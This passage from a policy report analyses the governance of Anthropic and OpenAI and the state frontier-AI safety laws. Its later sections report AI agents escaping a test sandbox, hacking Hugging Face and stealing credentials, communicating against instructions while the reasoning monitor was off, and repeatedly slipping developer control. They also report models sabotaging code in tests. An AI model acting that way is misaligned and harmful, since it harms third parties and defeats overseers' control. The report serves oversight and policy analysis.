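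Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October document, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
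| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share gives the founders control of everything stockholders generally vote on, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Any four of the seven can therefore decide. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Issuing more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote.

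The founders can also influence whether the Trust has a majority on the board. The Trust elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide another three seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires nominating committees to be independent, but exempts companies with a controlling holder.

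Suppose the trustees wanted to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, over a safety dispute. They cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and must act through the board. They could fill their three seats with directors who agreed with them, but would still need a fourth vote. The founders also control only three seats, so the seventh director would have the deciding vote. If that director sided with Amodei, the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent.

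In April 2026, the four directors chosen by the Trust were Daniela Amodei, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The Trust had therefore given one of its own seats to Daniela Amodei, a founder and senior executive. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that by the October filing, Hastings was lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell made up a safety and risk committee.

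The listing also appears to have changed who can use the removal clause. According to thezvi's reading of the October document, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards the supermajority, outside investors can no longer reach it without them. The trustees would then be protected from outside investors acting alone, but not from the people whose work they are supposed to oversee.

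OpenAI's equity-paid staff used their leverage against a cautious board, and Anthropic's staff now have formal votes as well. But Thezvi adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have less to gain personally from a higher share price. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though each still holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

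Founder control is conditional. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The Trust would then have to deal with ordinary shareholders without the founders' majority.

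### Pressure that votes do not stop

Public investors cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, and PBC status gives directors a legal reason to refuse them. Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer without breaching their duties, even if they thought him unfit to run the site. Anthropic also warned investors that it might delay or give up business for its mission, and they still bought $81.3 billion of shares. This is some evidence that a company with a mission structure can still raise capital, although the buyers may have expected that the mission would rarely cost them money.

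Suppliers and partners can put pressure on Anthropic without having a vote. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, was about $68 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Before voting to postpone a model, a director would have to consider whether the delay put that funding at risk.

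The company could still afford a short delay. Its cash, short-term investments and the roughly $79 billion it expected from the listing would cover three years of commitments at the coming year's rate, not counting other costs.

### A promise to pause, with a condition

Fried and Reiter quote a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic used to pause development of a model that "could be classified as dangerous", as it had promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, the company would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

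The change fits a belief that Morley and colleagues attributed to the founders in 2023, that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, a pause at Anthropic may leave the public in much the same danger while the more careful company loses customers and influence. But competitors are usually close behind one another, so the exception could apply most of the time. It also makes Anthropic's caution depend on that of its least careful capable rival.

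The Trust did not prevent the change, even though it already had the right to elect most of the board. The trustees may have found the reasoning convincing, or they may have given in to commercial pressure. Either way, a structure that lets people choose caution can't guarantee that they will.

In the two-developer game, the old policy would have limited Anthropic to a profit of 1 against a fast rival, while the new one lets it match the rival and earn 4. Suppose both firms adopt the new policy and can see each other's conduct. If one goes fast, the other follows, and each earns 4 instead of the 6 they would earn if both took care. Neither has much reason to go fast first unless it can hide its speed long enough to earn the 9 that comes from being fast alone. A conditional promise can therefore support restraint, but only if both firms make one and somebody can check their conduct.

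### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei called for wider restraint in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slowing down by even a year or two before models become critically capable, and using that time for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed outside evaluators embedded within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but thezvi reads its listing document as not committing it to slow down alone.

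Amodei's statement on the day of the listing was less conditional. He wrote that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the pledge in full. The pledge is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a competitor's release end a pause, unless Anthropic expects always to be confident by then. It is also a chief executive's statement, whereas the policy at least sets a condition that outsiders can compare with events.

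Anthropic has acted on its caution by pausing some of its training in 2026. That caution would face a harder test if the company had doubts about a finished model while a rival was selling something similar. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, despite Amodei's call for slower releases. That timing is consistent with a race, but it does not show that Anthropic shortened its tests. Embedded evaluators could help settle such questions if they see the evidence before a release and can publish their findings. But if the company admits evaluators by invitation, it can also withdraw their access when it dislikes their conclusions.

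Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when serving the public benefit becomes costly. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their models' limits on dangerous answers as competition grows, including from open Chinese models that may answer anything.

### Rivals without guardians

Fried and Reiter doubt that mission guardians at one or two companies can do much good. They argue that if a guarded company turns down a profitable opportunity because it is dangerous, unguarded companies will rush to take it. The guarded company loses the profit, and the public still faces the danger. Employees can make it easier for others to take the opportunity by bringing an abandoned project to another developer or founding a company to pursue it. Guardians who foresee this have less reason to stop the project.

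Fried and Reiter's argument is strongest for dangers from what AI can do once someone sells it. If Anthropic refused to offer a model that helped people attack computer networks, and another developer offered one three months later, the refusal would have protected the public for three months. The argument is weaker for accidents that begin inside a developer, because more careful testing at Anthropic makes an accident there less likely, whatever other developers do. Gan's model of three developers supports a middle position. In that model, one company that slowed down alone achieved about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Slowing down alone is therefore a poor substitute for the rule, but it reduces risk more than Fried and Reiter's argument would suggest.

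A careful company may also change what its competitors do. After Amodei's essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. This is the clearest sign that Anthropic can set a norm. But a pause can cost a company far more in sales than outside evaluators do, and a rival that copies the evaluators may not intend to copy the pause. And if the developer best known for caution makes its promise to pause conditional, others will find it easier to promise nothing stronger.

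Anthropic can also supply evidence that regulators would otherwise lack. Business Today reports that models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests by Anthropic. A legislature can use such findings without waiting for an accident, and a developer that applies a safeguard at commercial scale makes it harder for others to claim that the safeguard is impractical. Gadinis also observes that company rules often become statutes. But Anthropic has an interest in which rules become law, because requirements that it already meets would cost its competitors more. Its support for a law is therefore useful evidence that the law is workable, but weaker evidence that it is strict enough.

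### What a common rule would add

A law that made every developer stop when a model failed specified safety tests would remove the main excuse for not pausing. No competitor covered by the law could lawfully release the comparable model that would end Anthropic's promise. A cautious director would no longer have to argue for losing customers to a less careful rival. A pause would still make Google's revenue targets harder to meet, but any other developer whose model failed the tests would face the same difficulty. Foreign developers would still be a problem, as Kreps's example of Chinese models suggests, unless the law also covered foreign models sold in the country.

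A statute would also be harder to remove. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the Trust, and they can change the company's safety framework without overruling it. They could lobby against a law but not repeal it themselves. A regulator could act for people outside the company, who have no right to enforce the Trust.

The Trust could in turn help where such a law's tests are incomplete. A developer that cared only about compliance could release any model that passed, even if its own staff had found a danger the tests did not cover. Directors chosen by trustees who own no shares have more freedom to hold the model back. The trustees also have a right to information from the company. If the law let them pass evidence of a serious danger to a regulator, the regulator could learn of it without depending on the company's executives.

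This would work only if the trustees had secure control of the board majority they are supposed to elect. A legislature that wanted to rely on them could require that they alone appoint and remove the seventh director, and that no executive sit in a seat reserved for the Trust.

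## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: state attorneys general as overseers

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, on conditions negotiated by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, the attorneys general were already responsible for protecting its mission. They had no AI statute to apply and relied mainly on charity law. Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, can be enforced only by Anthropic and its stockholders.

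### Why two states had a say

American charity law commits a charity's assets to its stated purpose, and a state's attorney general enforces that commitment for the people the charity serves. OpenAI's founders set up their nonprofit in Delaware to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general therefore represents "all of humanity" in this case, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity supervision statute also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice cites that statute as the source of its authority.

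Delaware began its review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. That December, OpenAI proposed that a PBC would run the business while the nonprofit paid for projects in health care, education and science. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to intervene. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained of the petition's "serious misconceptions". The Delaware attorney general's office says the two attorneys general prompted the change. This is the office's own account, but OpenAI had good reason to compromise, since a lawsuit from either state could have delayed the conversion.

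### What OpenAI agreed to

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the conversion and includes former OpenAI staff, compared the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The main differences were these:

| | Before October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the PBC's directors and approves safety decisions |
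| Mission ahead of profit | On all questions | On none | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the investors' cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control | None over the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the written conditions |

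The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and lets it remove them. Stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining votes would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. On paper, this gives the Foundation more control over the board than Anthropic's trustees have, since they can fill only three of seven seats by themselves. The Foundation keeps this control only while it holds the Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give that up.

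The PBC's directors balance profit against the mission on most questions, as in any PBC, but they may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Suppose a model is ready to sell but its safety tests are incomplete, and another month of testing would cost $2 billion in sales. OpenAI's directors could not count the lost sales as a reason to release the model, though an ordinary PBC's directors could.

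The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's measured risk is below the level at which OpenAI's policy would block the release. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety actions, to be set out in a separate contract. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

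OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, and give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. None of these terms requires OpenAI to notify California before it releases a model, or to report a safety incident within a fixed time.

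The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes about its terms go to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. California also made its approval conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, so it could argue that a serious falsehood voided the approval. But a court would probably hesitate to reverse a restructuring after investors had put in billions of dollars relying on it. Separately, the attorneys general can still sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission.

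### How charity law and the structure support each other

Here, corporate governance makes government oversight possible. Under the December 2024 proposal, the nonprofit would have had no control over the business, so an attorney general who supervised the nonprofit could not have overseen the business through it. Only shareholders could have sued the public benefit corporation for disregarding its public benefit. Because the Foundation kept the power to appoint directors and halt releases, the attorneys general can ask whether it is using those powers properly.

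The states in turn make the structure harder to undo. One weakness of Caputo's proposal to protect safety staff was that a company could repeal its own rules, whereas OpenAI cannot cancel its commitments to California on its own. In the two-developer game, the agreement leaves the expected fine, *pF*, at zero, but makes it harder for investors or executives to reduce *s*, the value the company's governance puts on care.

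The committee's power to delay a model is also more practical than the directors' main power over Altman in 2023, which was to dismiss him. Delaying one model does not threaten employees' jobs or the company's survival, so staff and investors have less reason to revolt.

But the agreement does little about the commercial pressures that defeated the earlier board. It does not change how OpenAI pays its staff. In the same restructuring, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI now depends less on one supplier, but it has another large bill to pay even if a release is late.

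The states also had their greatest leverage before the deal closed, when they could threaten to block it. They may next have similar leverage when OpenAI seeks a public listing, which its finance chief has told staff will come in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation must approve the listing if it involves new stock that can vote for directors, and California must also receive notice if the listing weakens the Class N rights.

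### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. A director who votes for a risky release at the PBC could therefore have to decide, as a Foundation director, whether to remove herself from the PBC's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer the outlet's questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

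One advantage of shared directors is that they know the business they oversee. The states required yearly training on the directors' separate duties, which can remind them of a conflict but not remove it. The states also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the PBC's board.

Most PBC directors must also be independent of the company, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects the appointments to the expected listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Such ties make it harder to show that a director's judgment is independent,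 though they do not prove that the director would favour profit over safety.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the committee a member with long experience of AI safety research and, if he stays off the PBC's board, meets the requirement for a second separate director.

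### What "only the mission" can mean in court

A judge would find it hard to decide whether directors had considered only the mission, because people who share OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity disagree about whether a fast release helps. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agreed could vote for an early release and truthfully say that profit did not influence the vote.

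The directors in the earlier example are not allowed to count $2 billion of lost sales as a loss to stockholders. But they could argue that OpenAI needs the money for its mission, since a poorer OpenAI would do less safety research or fall behind a less careful rival. To prove a breach, a state would have to show that this argument was a pretext. Not For Private Gain therefore recommends that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons for important decisions. Such records would help most in clear cases, such as when a director had written to colleagues about the share price. They would be unlikely to prove a breach by directors who honestly believed that speed was good for humanity.

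OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. The attorneys general had the PBC adopt the Charter's principles. But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally. OpenAI would also decide which rivals shared its values and how close they were to AGI.

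Charity law requires the Foundation both to serve its purpose and to protect its assets, which are mostly shares in OpenAI. These two aims can conflict. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to help check that the nonprofit received a fair stake, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A release that raises the share price gives the Foundation more to spend on curing diseases, while halting a release may leave it with less. The Foundation is therefore one of the largest stockholders in a company whose directors must ignore stockholders' interests in safety decisions under the mission-only rule.

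### Who can check

The attorneys general's offices are law offices with few technical staff. Delaware's announcement mentions outside lawyers and financial advisers for its review, but no AI specialists. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. If a dangerous model passed OpenAI's tests, the memorandum would not let California bill the Foundation for an expert to examine it.

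The committee is closer to the models, but its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that it had its own staff. The PBC must lend the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree about how much. The Foundation could use this term to staff the committee, but borrowed employees would still work for the company they were checking, so the committee would also need some experts whom the PBC did not employ.

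Charity law also does not cover developers that were never charities, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. Even if the attorneys general enforced it perfectly against OpenAI, its competitors would therefore still be free to move faster, and OpenAI would be in the position of the careful firm in the two-developer game. Founders could also avoid such oversight by starting a company instead of a nonprofit.

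### What the Musk trial revealed

Musk's lawsuit produced the best public evidence about the committee. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two model releases and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony shows that the committee has used its power without a crisis like that of 2023. It is weaker evidence of how the committee would fare in a serious conflict, because the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or at what cost.

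Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit does not do. Still, "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

The verdict that month concerned Musk's own claims and did not decide whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the states. Musk sued in federal court, but under California's memorandum, disputes about its terms go to a state court. The memorandum also does not affect OpenAI's or California's rights in other lawsuits. The attorneys general can therefore still enforce the 2025 conditions, whatever the outcome of a private lawsuit.

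### The July 2026 incident and the pauses

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

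The earlier warnings matter most for judging OpenAI's governance. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's reports and press coverage, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The system that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on the tests.

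These decisions formally fell within the committee's remit because they concerned safety during development. The public record does not show whether anyone told the committee about the warnings or whether it approved the return to testing. The memorandum may leave a gap if staff handle a warning without telling the PBC's directors. Kolter has a right to the information that the directors regularly get and any other safety information shared with them, but that right would not cover such a warning. A committee that mainly reviews finished models before release may also learn too late about dangers that arise during testing. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

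In August OpenAI paused part of its training and testing after finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It kept many tasks on hold until they met stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The framework was supposed to specify safeguards for critical models before OpenAI built one, but when OpenAI classified Astra as critical on 1 September, it had not updated the framework since April 2025. In late September OpenAI announced a further pause, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

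The pauses show that OpenAI could accept delay while preparing to list its shares, but not that the 2025 structure caused it to. Executives had their own reasons to stop after a public break-in, including the threat of lawsuits or another attack. If the committee ordered a pause or insisted on shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a record of that decision would be the strongest evidence yet that the structure works. The memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least annually, and the first report would be an obvious place to publish such a record.

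### California sues under other laws

After the break-in, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. The attorneys general relied on consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. None were from Delaware or California, and Delaware appears to have taken no public action over the incident.

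California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November it sued the Foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

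The state's two claims are for unfair competition, which in California includes misleading business statements, and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community. Neither rests on charity law. They are probably easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only rule, because the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened in its tests, without showing what its directors were thinking. They also offer remedies that the memorandum lacks. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away profits from any misconduct and impose penalties, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* report.

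The penalties alone would hardly deter OpenAI. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted all 17,000 of the agents' actions as separate violations by both defendants, the total would be $85 million, about 0.01 percent of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Any penalty on the Foundation would also come out of money meant for charity. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more.

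The lawsuit also casts doubt on how much the state learned from the memorandum's regular meetings. Despite these meetings, California needed subpoenas to investigate the incident, and it complains that OpenAI responded with public blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Neither side has published what they discussed at the meetings, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI mentioned the earlier escapes or whether the state asked about them.

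California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI even though the state had reasons to be lenient. The first commitment in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and the Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI companies, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. General laws of the kind Bonta used can also be applied to developers that were never charities, and eight other states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. But such suits usually come after harm has occurred, and each binds only the company that loses it. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers directly.

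## California, New York and Illinois: laws that prescribe internal safety governance

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively) that set duties for large AI developers before any harm occurs, whether or not the developers began as charities. Each law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, explain in it how the company ensures that staff carry it out, and follow it, but the company still decides how much risk to accept.

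California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he described it as a blueprint for other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026.

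### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

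The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A death like the one alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI* falls outside these laws.

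| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Internal governance in the framework | Practices to ensure that the company carries out its plan | The same, described "in detail" | The same as California |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services | Report within 72 hours to a new office in the financial regulator | Report within 72 hours to the emergency management agency and attorney general |
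| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel | No special protection | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before a release. The laws cover internal governance, another of the ten, in a single line. None of the laws requires a board safety committee, independent directors or a chief risk officer. A company could give a committee of outside directors a veto over releases, or put in charge a manager who reports to the head of sales.

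New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a statement naming its main owners before it operates a frontier model in the state. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, but a publicly traded company must name only those with 50 percent or more. These statements may reveal little about who controls a company like Anthropic, whose founders control most votes through a share with no claim on profits.

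Amendments weakened California's law shortly before it passed. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Developers must still assess the risks of models they use internally, but they now send the state confidential summaries and do not have to publish them.

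### Management-based regulation

The policy scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this method in a 2003 article, *Management-Based Regulation*. It requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, in the stricter versions, carry out the plan. Regulators can instead prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter for a factory chimney, or a result, such as a limit on the chimney's emissions. Food safety rules are often management-based. A fish processor, for example, identifies the steps at which contamination could enter, sets a limit for each, such as a cooking temperature, and keeps records that an inspector can read.

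In the AI version, a developer might commit in writing not to release a model that helps a novice make a dangerous virus until it has added certain safeguards. The statute doesn't mention viruses or say how to test for such help. But once the developer has published that commitment, it breaks the law if it releases the model without the safeguards.

Coglianese and Lazer think the method suits industries whose companies differ too much for one technical rule, and whose results a regulator cannot easily measure. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because regulators cannot directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. There are only a few developers, and they differ less from one another than food companies do, but their methods change so fast that a technical rule for one generation of models may not fit the next.

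### What changes inside a company

Without such a law, a safety framework is a company policy that executives can waive. Suppose a framework requires a safety review before every release, and the chief executive wants to skip one to launch before a competitor. Under SB 53, an employee who objects can tell the company's lawyers that skipping the review is illegal, rather than having to argue that caution is good for business.

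Directors have reason to listen to her even though the fines are small. Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly let their company break the law as acting in bad faith, and the business judgment rule does not protect bad faith. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every 16 minutes, so a penalty of that size adds almost nothing to the expected fine, *pF*, in the two-developer game. The law's effect inside the company comes mainly through *s*, because directors who would accept a commercial risk may still refuse to break a statute.

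Whistleblower protection gives the state information that it could not collect itself. Safety staff know which warnings a company received and dismissed, but a state agency does not, and it cannot test a model it has never seen. California and Illinois forbid a developer to punish these employees, or to silence them by contract, if they have reasonable cause to report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. In the game's terms, this raises *p*, the chance of detection, under other laws as well as these statutes. For example, an attorney general who learns of a false safety claim this way could also sue under consumer protection law.

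The anonymous internal channel may matter as much. A large developer must send an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in them. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on the chief executive to tell them about risks. Written warnings from staff give a board another source of information and make it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know.

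These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may have to rely on general employment law, as all staff in New York must. A California employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. Illinois's SB 315 creates no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, so an employee there would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act.

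### Incidents that may not count

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. As far as is known, the break-in injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion of damage.

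The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls and materially increasing catastrophic risk by doing so. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills, so lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived anyone, what the test was designed to elicit and how much the escape increased the risk. A reporting law is most useful when it covers near misses, because a regulator can act on them before people get hurt, but this definition leaves many of them out.

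California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not rest on SB 53, and the state does not appear to have collected any penalty under the law by December 2026. California might have a case under SB 53 if OpenAI's safety framework counts as the one the law requires. OpenAI classified Astra as critical without first updating that framework for such models, so California could argue that OpenAI broke its own plan. OpenAI could reply that it had paused work on Astra and tightened its security in the meantime.

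### Evidence from pollution planning

The best-known test of management-based regulation comes from factories. During the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. A plant in Massachusetts, for example, had to study its processes and write a plan, but did not have to carry it out. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear used a national register of toxic releases to track just over 31,000 plants. She compared changes in releases at plants in the 14 states with changes at plants elsewhere, so that she would not mistake a nationwide trend for an effect of the laws.

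Plants under a planning law cut their releases by roughly 30 percent relative to other plants, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution. That is a large effect for a law that set no limit on pollution. After about six years, however, Bennear could no longer detect a difference.

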